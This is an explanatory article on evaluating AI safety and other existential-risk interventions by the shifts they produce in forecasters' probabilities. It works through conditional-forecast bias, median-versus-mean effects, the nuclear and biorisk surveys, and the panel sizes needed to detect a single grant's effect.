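# Judging AI safety interventions by how much they shift forecast probabilities

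## The missing feedback and the proposal to use forecasts

AI safety is research, policy and advocacy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it is about catastrophe, an event in which AI kills a sizeable share of humanity or all of it. Funders want to know which projects make such an event less likely, and by how much. Some people in the field propose asking forecasters. If forecasters with good judgement put the risk at 10% without a project and at 9.9% with it, the project gets credit for the difference. That difference is a forecast shift, meaning a change in a stated probability that someone credits to an intervention, such as a grant, a piece of research, a law or a public campaign.

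### Why outcomes give so little feedback

Suppose a charity hands out bed nets in some villages and not in others, with 100,000 children in each group. In a year, malaria kills 600 children in the villages without nets and 450 in the villages with them. Chance alone would very rarely produce a difference that large, so the charity can credit the nets with saving roughly 150 lives. If a critic doubts the figure, someone can repeat the trial in another district.

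*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), an analysis written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive, calls randomised trials the gold standard in medicine and global development. Such trials are impossible for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), because nobody can start up several worlds and try a different strategy in each. Suppose an AI safety project lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 10% to 9.99%. Across ten thousand copies of the world, 999 would end in catastrophe instead of 1,000. Observing a single world provides little evidence of that difference. If 2050 arrives without a catastrophe, that outcome had a 90.01% chance with the project and a 90% chance without it. The ratio of those probabilities, which measures how strongly the outcome supports the claim that the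 project worked, is about 1.0001, where 1 would be no evidence at all.

Another problem is how long forecasts can take to resolve. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a domain with "slow accuracy feedback", in which the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to settle. According to Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made forecasting tournaments well known, dealt with vague predictions by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford adds that waiting is an unsatisfactory tactic when the prediction is that all humans will die.

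Evaluators can count more immediate results, such as papers published, fellows trained or bills amended, and NunoSempere recommends estimates of this kind. He also notes that to say how many papers equal one amended bill, an evaluator needs either a judgement of their relative value or an estimate of how much each changes the risk. It can even be unclear whether an intervention lowers or raises the risk. NunoSempere allows that the AI safety community, by advertising how powerful AI could become, may have attracted investors who care little about the dangers.

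### The proposal and its three versions

In its general form the proposal is a subtraction:

credit = P(catastrophe without the work) − P(catastrophe with the work)

Nobody can observe either probability, so the proposal uses forecasters' stated probabilities instead. In *.01% Fund*, Linch (2022), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sketched a fund based on this idea. It would give seed money to projects that would, if everything went well, cut existential risk by more than 0.01 percentage points, and might later hire teams of skilled forecasters to help check the numbers. By September 2022, Linch had no real plans to launch it.

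To make a with-and-without estimate, forecasters state the probability of a catastrophe twice, once assuming an intervention happens and once assuming it does not. Karger and colleagues call the difference absolute risk mitigation, or ARM. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), for example, AI experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% under business as usual and at 12% if governments and companies make pragmatic efforts against the risk. The team deliberately kept its description of those efforts brief and concedes that experts may have imagined different policies, so the 9.5-point difference cannot be attributed to any particular law.

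For a before-and-after reading, the evaluator compares the value of an already published forecast just before an event with its value just after, so no special question is needed. Ulrik Horn made a check of this kind on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. If a published probability of AI catastrophe fell from 6% the day before a treaty to 5.8% the day after, the treaty would get credit for a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. Suitable forecast series now exist. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which builds on Tetlock's work, launched a dashboard on which AI models re-estimate such risks every week. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports initial probabilities of 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050 for an AI-caused event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

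A forecast can also change when the danger has not. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomised trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work. The trial gave them information about an existing risk but did not reduce that risk.

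A different approach is to offer prizes for changing a judge's probability. A sponsor names a judge, the judge states a probability, and the sponsor pays whoever persuades the judge to change it. In 2022, for example, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its own probabilities about AI. A winning argument can raise or lower the probability, and the prize rewards that change whether or not anyone has made the world safer.

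### Probabilities, panels and scores

A subjective probability is a degree of belief written as a number. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance would think ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Because the number reflects what that person knows and suspects, two well-informed people can give different numbers without either having miscalculated. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Calibration means that, of all the events a forecaster gave a 10% chance, about one in ten happened. Nobody has such a record for the end of civilisation. Very small probabilities are also hard to judge. Karger and colleagues note from psychology that people overweight chances near zero when a question makes them salient, and otherwise underweight or ignore them.

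Evaluators usually ask a panel of experts, volunteers or AI systems, and they often report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked. If five forecasters give 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 25%, the median is 2% and the mean is 6.7%. If a new law then leads the most worried forecaster to drop from 25% to 15%, the mean falls by two percentage points and the median doesn't change. The size of a forecast shift therefore depends partly on whether evaluators report the median or the mean.

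A prediction market combines opinions through trade. A contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. People buy if they think the event is likelier than the price implies and sell if they think it is less likely, so a price of ten cents corresponds to a probability of roughly 10%. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that these markets became a multi-billion-dollar industry this year. They work poorly for extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen, and a bet against it ties up money for decades. Karger and colleagues prefer polls of forecasters for existential risk, partly because polls have tended to beat markets on questions that run for months or years.

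Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that closed within a year or so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes that record as one over short time horizons. It announced the results of a 2022 tournament that included both superforecasters and specialists in the risks themselves. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview that superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 1%, and the specialists put it at 6% (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not bring the two groups into agreement, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts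 of existential risk*. This gap matters when projects are credited by how much they shift forecasts, because no project can take more than one percentage point off a risk of 1%.

It is hard to say which camp deserves more trust. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. That is a reason to trust them less on AI capabilities, though a person can misjudge how fast a technology will advance and still judge its dangers well.

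AI systems can now make up the panel too. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question on ordinary questions about what will happen, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. But a with-and-without estimate consists of two conditional forecasts, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. Alexander (2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

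A question resolves when someone can settle it as true or false under rules written in advance. These rules define "catastrophe" differently across forecasts. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues counted anything above a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, among other thresholds. A one-point shift in the first probability is therefore not equivalent to a one-point shift in the second.

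Once a question has resolved, the Brier score can measure how far a forecast was from the outcome. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the event does not occur and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. (Karger and colleagues use a doubled version that runs from 0 to 2.) The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. It is of little use for judging small shifts. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 9.99% scores 0.00998 and one who said 10% scores 0.01, but a single outcome cannot show which forecast was closer to the truth.

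A change in risk can be stated in absolute or relative terms, and the two are easy to confuse. In absolute terms, a move from 10% to 9% is one percentage point, or 100 basis points. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), experts considered a world in which AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% in that world, and at 0.4% if AI companies and sellers of synthetic DNA also had safeguards in place. That is a fall of 0.85 percentage points, or 85 basis points, and a relative cut of about two thirds. A reader of Linch's proposal had to ask whether "0.01%" meant percentage points. It meant 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point, whereas a relative cut of 0.01% in a 10% risk is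 only a tenth of a basis point.

Another commenter on the same proposal pointed out that counting basis points of total risk oddly makes the value of work on one danger depend on the size of the others. Removing a 1% danger counts for 100 basis points if there is no other danger. If an independent danger is already 99% likely to wipe out humanity, the same work lowers the total risk from 99.01% to 99% and counts for one basis point.

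### What funders see in the measure

The main attraction of using forecasts is that they put different interventions on a common scale. Technical research produces papers, a campaign produces public pressure and a law produces duties for companies, but a forecaster can in principle estimate how much each changes the same probability. Suppose a $4 million research programme reduces the risk by two basis points and a $1 million legal campaign reduces it by one. The research costs $2 million per basis point and the campaign costs $1 million, so a funder who believes the estimates should give the next dollar to the campaign. NunoSempere expects such direct estimates to be very speculative but still finds them enticing, because they would make interventions straightforward to compare. Linch also hoped that a clear numerical target would push applicants to look for very good projects instead of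 settling for mediocre ones.

A forecast is also available early. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the training of its next model. The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, perhaps slightly more. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and is in days, so a funder who wants basis points would still have to convert two or three days into a change in probability.

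Organisations have begun to choose between policies in this way. *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the Forecasting Research Institute's main lines of work, as a way to identify the most promising policies. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop where technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters gave probabilities for questions about AI risk and policy. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the organisers asked readers not to treat the median forecasts as fully authoritative.

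In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger compares forecasts of existential risk with the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. Those surveys give policymakers a shared starting point and let them see beliefs change over time, and he would like forecasts of catastrophe to do the same. The comparison is only partly fair, because forecasters of existential risk have nothing like the monthly inflation figures that show forecasters when they are repeatedly wrong.

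Linch was enthusiastic about basis points but meant to keep the fund mainly out of AI. Linch thought the field lacked the strategic clarity to say with confidence whether a given piece of work raised or lowered the risk. Forecasters can still put a number on the risk, but its usefulness depends on two things. The first is whether the number falls when the world gets safer and stays put when it does not. The second is what people are encouraged to do when they can earn the same credit by making AI safer or by influencing the forecasters.

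## Asking forecasters for the risk with and without a policy

In 2022 Karger and colleagues described a detailed version of the with-and-without estimate called a risk-mitigation tournament. Teams of experts and skilled forecasters estimate how each policy on a list would change the probability of a catastrophe if society implemented it immediately and nothing else changed. Each team also predicts the other team's answers and is scored on those predictions, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The goal is for the teams to rank the policies in the same order. If they don't, the organisers can show each team the other's forecasts and reasons and run another round.

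### Absolute risk mitigation

The tournament produces an ARM for each policy, which is the probability of a catastrophe without the policy minus the probability with it. (The paper's printed equation reverses the two terms, which would give every helpful policy a negative score, but its definition in words uses the order given here.) Karger and colleagues want forecasters to think in absolute terms because halving a 1-in-1,000 threat does more good than halving a 1-in-100,000 threat.

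Karger and colleagues illustrate the measure with a policy-maker who worries about biological weapons and consults one trusted expert. In their example, forecasters put the chance that these weapons wipe out humanity by 2100 at 10%, and the expert's chosen policy would lower it to 8%, an ARM of two percentage points. They suppose that a tournament would find a policy worth 2.4 points, and that better questions, forecasts and explanations beforehand could raise this to 4.3. They call these effect sizes guesswork.

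To compare policies that cost different amounts, they divide ARM by cost. They also give an example in which this ratio is a poor guide. One policy costs $1 million and lowers the risk by 1%, another costs $100 million and lowers it by 2%, and a third costs $1 billion and lowers it by 5%. If those cuts are percentage points, the cheapest policy costs $1 million per point, and the others cost $50 million and $200 million per point. But a government that can spend up to $100 million and adopt only one policy should choose the $100 million one, because it removes the most risk within the budget. This assumes the government has no better use for the other $99 million. If that money could buy more than one point of risk reduction elsewhere, the $1 million policy would be the better choice.

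A team's values can influence these estimates. A team that thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it may favour whatever policy is already in place. Karger and colleagues suggest describing the same programme in two ways. For example, a $10 billion-a-year asteroid monitoring system can be described as something society already pays for or as one new option among many. If the goal is to save as many lives as possible, a team's ranking should be the same under both descriptions.

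Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to imagine that a policy is implemented immediately, though they acknowledge that no government could do this. They do so because an ordinary question about a future policy mixes up how likely society is to act by some date with what the action would achieve. A steep carbon tax might work well, yet look useless to a forecaster who expects politicians to pass it too late to prevent serious damage. Assuming immediate implementation removes political feasibility from the question. It also addresses what economists call endogeneity, which here means that a policy is more likely to be adopted in a worse world, or in a better one.

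The drawback, as Karger and colleagues concede, is that such counterfactual claims "can never be objectively resolved". Suppose a government adopts a policy in 2028 and the world gets through the century safely. Scorers can check the forecast that assumed adoption in 2028, but not the forecasts that assumed the policy was never adopted or was adopted on the day of the survey. Two teams can also agree on an ARM because they share a misconception. Karger and colleagues consider this problem worse for policy estimates than for their tournaments on explanations, where scorers can test whether an explanation improved forecasts of events that resolved.

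Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried a smaller exercise of this kind at their 2023 workshop on AI policy. About twenty participants worked from four scenarios for 2030, and most questions were about nearer outcomes than catastrophe. For AI hardware policies, for example, they compared a 51% with a 68% chance that more than ten organisations would be at the front of AI development in 2030.

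### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

A survey could ask forecasters for the probability of an AI catastrophe if a certain law passes and the probability if it doesn't. The difference between the two can make a helpful law look harmful, even when the forecasters make no mistake.

Imagine that the world is either alarming, with AI systems that are powerful and hard to control, or calm, and that the alarming world has a probability of 30%. Legislators in the alarming world have seen frightening incidents and pass the law with probability 80%. In the calm world they pass it with probability 10%. The risk of catastrophe in the alarming world is 20% without the law and 15% with it, and in the calm world it is 4% without the law and 3% with it. The law therefore helps in both worlds, and its average effect is

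0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 percentage points.

Now count the catastrophes in 10,000 worlds that follow these probabilities.

| | Worlds with the law | Catastrophes with the law | Worlds without the law | Catastrophes without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 2,400 | 360 | 600 | 120 |
| Calm | 700 | 21 | 6,300 | 252 |
| Total | 3,100 | 381 | 6,900 | 372 |
| Risk | | 12.3% | | 5.4% |

A perfectly informed forecaster would answer 12.3% if the law passes and 5.4% if it doesn't. An evaluator who subtracted these numbers would conclude that the law adds 6.9 points of risk, when it actually removes 2.2. The law's passage is evidence that the forecaster lives in an alarming world. About 77% of the worlds with the law are alarming, compared with 9% of the worlds without it, and this difference raises the forecast by more than the law lowers it.

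Neither scoring nor a consistency check would expose the error. A proper scoring rule rewards exactly these answers, 12.3% and 5.4%. A consistency check requires a forecaster's overall probability to lie between the two conditional ones, and the overall risk in the example, 7.5%, lies between them.

Some forecasters do seem to see AI regulation as a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute ran Wave 9 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Respondents who expected this to happen early pointed out that Anthropic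 had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

The bias can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If careful governments are the ones that pass the law, and they also reduce the risk in many other ways, the forecast risk with the law will be low partly because of those other measures.

One remedy is to ask about each kind of world separately and average the effects, as in the 2.2-point calculation. Karger and colleagues propose something similar, a tree with branches for the policy and for the main risk factors. Forecasters estimate the risk at the end of each branch, and the organisers average these risks, giving more weight to more likely branches. But if forecasters give the alarming world a weight of 77% on the side with the law, because laws and alarming worlds tend to occur together, the tree produces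 12.3% again. The weight should be 30% on both sides, unless the law itself makes an alarming world less likely. Assuming that the law is implemented immediately helps forecasters get this right, because a law that the organisers merely stipulate is not evidence about the world. Forecasters still have to think of every factor that affects both the law and the risk, and they cannot be sure they have found them all.

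### Asking only for the causal effect

Survey designers can also tell forecasters what to leave out of their estimates. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

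Participants completed two surveys. In the first, they gave forecasts conditional on events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The researchers warn against reading these forecasts as causal effects. The second survey covered policies, and participants had to count only what a policy would cause. For example, an arms control agreement between Russia and the United States might lower a forecast because it limits the number of weapons, or because it shows that relations have improved. The researchers told participants to count only the first reason. Participants also assumed that work on each policy would begin at once, and they estimated the chance of adoption separately.

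This design comes closest to what Karger and colleagues had proposed, but it's impossible to tell from the answers whether participants followed the instruction. A forecaster who let the good news about relations affect the estimate would still give a plausible number. The researchers did drop answers to the first survey's conditional questions that were inconsistent or contradicted the forecaster's written reasons. They dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts, though 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped.

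Of the six general policies in the survey, forecasters expected a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis to help most. The median expert thought it would cut the risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. For all six policies together, the relative cuts were 50% and 42%. However, 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons would raise the risk, since it could slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence.

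In absolute terms, the two groups were much further apart, with a median cut from all six policies of two percentage points among experts and 0.3 among superforecasters. The groups roughly agree on how well the policies would work as a package but disagree about how much risk there is to remove, and a policy's ARM depends on both. A funder could therefore make a project look several times more valuable by consulting a more worried panel.

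### AI-enabled epidemics and safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) applied the with-and-without approach to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

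Participants then reconsidered the risk under thirteen scenarios about what AI could do. In one, an AI system in early 2026 matches the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk in that scenario at 1.5%, a fivefold increase. The estimate rose because a high score would be evidence that AI could give more help than the experts had thought to someone who wanted to start an epidemic. The test result would not itself raise the risk.

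Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. An expert who had put the risk at 1.5% in this scenario should then have moved their overall estimate towards 1.5%.

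There is some reason to doubt that forecasters did. In a later survey connected with a laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028. The median was again 0.3%, and at least three quarters of them gave 1% or less. The panel was different and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, so the comparison cannot show that any individual was inconsistent. But it suggests that a panel's forecast for a hypothetical event may poorly predict what forecasters will say once it has happened.

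The study is also the source of the earlier figures of a 1.25% yearly risk, falling to 0.4% with safeguards, in a world where AI lets half of all non-experts make influenza virus. The implied ARM is 0.85 percentage points a year. One safeguard required the most advanced AI models to stay closed, so that nobody could download and alter them, and to have protection against users who try to trick them into giving dangerous help. The other was a law in major economies requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

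These are yearly risks, so they accumulate. If both stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 11.8% without the safeguards and 3.9% with them, a gap of nearly eight points. But the experts gave forecasts only for 2028, and only for a world in which AI has this dangerous ability. If the chance of such a world were one in ten, it would contribute 0.085 points to the yearly ARM of adopting the safeguards now, in addition to whatever they achieve in other worlds.

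The researchers fixed what AI can do, which ruled out the most obvious way safeguards could be a sign of danger. But if every major economy screens DNA orders, governments probably take epidemics seriously in other ways too. They may have better vaccines, for instance, or spot outbreaks sooner, and those measures may account for some of the 0.85 points.

### Medians and the size of an effect

The 0.85-point figure is the difference between two medians, so it may differ from the typical expert's estimate of the safeguards' effect. An example with three invented forecasters shows how.

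| Forecaster | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Cut in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| B | 1.25% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| C | 6% | 0.4% | 5.6 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The two medians match those of the real study, but the median cut is only 0.1 points because the middle forecaster is B without safeguards and C with them. Other sets of answers would give the same two medians and a median cut above 0.85 points. Means avoid this problem because the difference between two means always equals the mean of the differences. In the example, the mean cut is about 1.9 points, but nearly all of it comes from C.

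The same thing happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again after seeing the results of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast fell by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.2%. But 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, so the median change was zero.

Williams, Karger and colleagues published both relative and absolute cuts for the nuclear policies, so readers can see how large the discrepancy gets. The table below shows the experts' figures. The third column applies the median relative cut to the median risk of 5%, as someone working from the headline figures would.

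| Policy | Median relative cut | That cut applied to a 5% risk | Median absolute cut | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 1.25 points | 0.85 points | 0.02 to 4.4 |
| Reviews of safeguards against accidental launch | 20% | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0 to 2 |
| Ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 0 to 3 |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 0.45 points | 0.01 points | 0 to 2 |
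| All six general policies | 50% | 2.5 points | 2 points | 0.18 to 5 |

For the treaty on bomb material, the cut calculated from the headline figures is 45 times the median absolute cut. About 42% of the experts expected no cut from this treaty. The median lies just above those zeros, among experts who expected a tiny cut, in many cases probably because they thought the risk was small to begin with. Evaluators can avoid the discrepancy by subtracting each forecaster's two probabilities first and then taking the median of the differences. They should also publish the spread, because the median cut for this treaty was only 0.01 points even though a quarter of the experts expected a cut of two points or more.

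Confidence intervals do not show this spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's charts for the biological study include 95% confidence intervals around the medians for the AI scenarios. These intervals show how much the median might change with a different group of similar experts. They are not ranges for the true risk, and with enough experts they can be narrow even when the experts disagree widely. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers about 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

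The nuclear survey also provides enough information to estimate ARM per dollar roughly. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked how likely governments were to adopt each policy, and how likely they would be if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. For the crisis network, the experts' medians were 15% and 25%. Multiplying that 10-point increase by the 0.85-point cut in risk if the network is adopted gives a reduction of 8.5 basis points, at about $59 million per basis point. The superforecasters' medians were 10% and 18% for adoption and 0.1 points for the cut, which gives a reduction of 0.8 basis points for the same money, or about $625 million per basis point.

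Both prices were calculated by multiplying medians, so they have the same weakness as the differences. For example, the median expert thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption by 1.4, but the median chances, 15% without the money and 25% with it, differ by a factor of nearly 1.7. The calculation also assumes that a network would help just as much if governments decided on it up to three years later.

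### Slow and rapid AI progress

LEAP's Wave 9 includes a pair of forecasts that look like an estimate of what slowing AI down would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. Respondents answered for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The medians for the experts were:

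| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Introducing LEAP* gives examples of rapid progress, such as AI that does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

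The gap by 2100 is eight percentage points. A policy that turned the rapid scenario into the slow one and changed nothing else might deserve credit for all eight. The institute is more cautious, writing that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. Part of the gap is probably causal. Both optimistic and pessimistic respondents wrote that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt, and a policy that slowed progress would restore some of that time.

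But progress may also be slow for reasons that no policy can create. Current methods may stop improving, and AI systems that could threaten humanity may be much harder to build than researchers expected. An expert who hears that progress was slow until 2030 will think this more likely and lower the forecast for 2100. A treaty that delays the training of new models does not make such systems harder to build. If they are easy to build, the world with the treaty may face the risk that comes with rapid progress a few years later, with somewhat better preparation. The expert might then put the risk at 9% instead of 10%, and the treaty's ARM would be one point.

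The scenarios also differ by far more than most policies could achieve. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A policy may also have side effects that don't occur when progress slows by itself. For instance, if only the most careful companies obey a pause, less careful ones may take the lead. The comparison could instead understate a policy's benefit. Progress might be slow because of a war between major powers, which could make a catastrophe more likely. The forecast risk for the slow world would then be higher than it would be after a peaceful agreement to slow down.

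To estimate the effect of slowing AI progress, the institute would have to describe a particular policy, such as a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model. Each expert would then give the risk with the limit in force from tomorrow and the risk without it, with everything else as it is now. An expert could, without contradiction, put the risk at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and believe that this limit would lower the risk by half a percentage point, or raise it.

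## Estimating the effect of a single grant

A limit on computing power would bind every major AI company, so an expert can reasonably estimate that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. A grant usually pays a few people for a year or two, and its effect is probably hundreds or thousands of times smaller. An effect that small is hard to estimate and even harder to detect in a panel's answers.

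### The GovAI estimate

In 2022 Nuño Sempere, in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, made a rough estimate for GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance that began at Oxford University. (He is the NunoSempere who wrote the analysis for SoGive.) He gave a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, before 2030. If that happens, he put the chance that it happens in Britain at 30%, and the chance that the builder is then DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, at 90%. He supposed that GovAI's efforts raise the chance of AGI going well from 50% to 55%. Multiplied together, these inputs give

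0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16.2 basis points.

Sempere's post gives 8.1 basis points, which requires also multiplying by the initial 50%. That would make sense if GovAI raised the probability by 5% in relative terms, from 50% to 52.5%, but he describes a rise from 50% to 55%.

To allow for uncertainty, he then replaced each number with a range, such as 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030 and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect. He reported 52 basis points, but the averages of the ranges are roughly 9%, 25%, 89% and 2.6 percentage points, and their product is 5.2 basis points. He probably misplaced a decimal point. Later in the post, he uses 72 basis points for the same estimate.

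Sempere did not rely heavily on any of these figures. He described the inputs as "very quick numbers" and the way he chose the most important one as "very crude". He settled on five points mostly because Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, had become DeepMind's head of long-term strategy and governance. He could imagine a better estimate being anywhere from below half a point to above five. At half a point, GovAI's effect would be 1.6 basis points. The calculation leaves out anything GovAI achieves outside DeepMind, for instance by training people who go on to work in government.

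Even a correct figure would describe GovAI's work as a whole rather than a single grant. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave $429,770 for the Oxford research. If that grant accounted for a tenth of an effect of 16.2 basis points, it lowered the risk by about 1.6 basis points.

### What a million dollars might buy

Sempere compared his estimate with prices that Linch had suggested in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a forum discussion among effective altruists. Linch was comfortable paying $100 million to reduce existential risk by one basis point if the estimate behind it was resilient, and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. At the lower price, even a reduction of 5.2 basis points would be worth $520 million, which makes GovAI a bargain.

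At a price of $100 million per basis point, an ordinary grant of $1 million is good enough if it lowers the risk by just 0.01 basis points, or one chance in a million. Someone asked Linch whether the same rate should apply to a $100,000 project that lowers the risk by a tenth as much. Linch agreed in principle but added, "I don't know how you can get robust estimates that low." In 2022 Linch warned that the prices were off the cuff and that too many decisions might come to depend on them.

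NunoSempere estimated the effect of an individual from that of the whole AI safety community. He assumed that the community had cut existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, and that it consisted of 300 to 10,000 people who had each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years. His resulting estimate ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of $26.7 million. At the median, $1 million buys about 0.04 basis points.

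*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives a more optimistic estimate. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe, and in this model one more career in AI safety averts 49 of them, or about half a basis point. The model assumes that growing the workforce from 350 to 100,000 could cut the risk by 20 percentage points, with each newcomer contributing less than the one before. The paper describes this model as extremely naive.

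### How many forecasters it takes to detect a grant

Suppose an evaluator asks each forecaster for the risk with and without a grant, subtracts, and averages the differences. Forecasters will disagree about the difference, and the standard deviation measures how widely. The uncertainty of the average is the standard error, which equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of forecasters. By a common rule, a shift counts as detected if it is at least two standard errors from zero. If the differences have a standard deviation of s and the true shift is d, the number of forecasters needed is

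n = (2s / d)²

With a standard deviation of one percentage point and a shift of 0.01 points, n is 200², or 40,000. Halving the shift quadruples n. The table uses the same standard deviation for the effects above.

| Effect | Reduction in risk | Forecasters needed |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's whole effort | 16.2 basis points | about 150 |
| A project that lowers the risk by 0.01 points | 1 basis point | 40,000 |
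| One more AI safety career | 0.49 basis points | about 167,000 |
| $1 million at $26.7 million per basis point | 0.037 basis points | about 29 million |
| $1 million at $100 million per basis point | 0.01 basis points | 400 million |

These numbers understate how many forecasters the evaluator needs to detect a shift reliably. If the true shift is two standard errors, the observed average will fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. To detect a one-basis-point shift four times out of five, the evaluator needs about 80,000 forecasters.

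Real panels are far smaller. The 2022 tournament on existential risks had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On the same assumptions, a panel of that size can detect a shift of about 15 basis points. If Sempere's inputs are right, that is just enough to detect the effect of all of GovAI's work, but not the effect of a grant that paid for a tenth of it.

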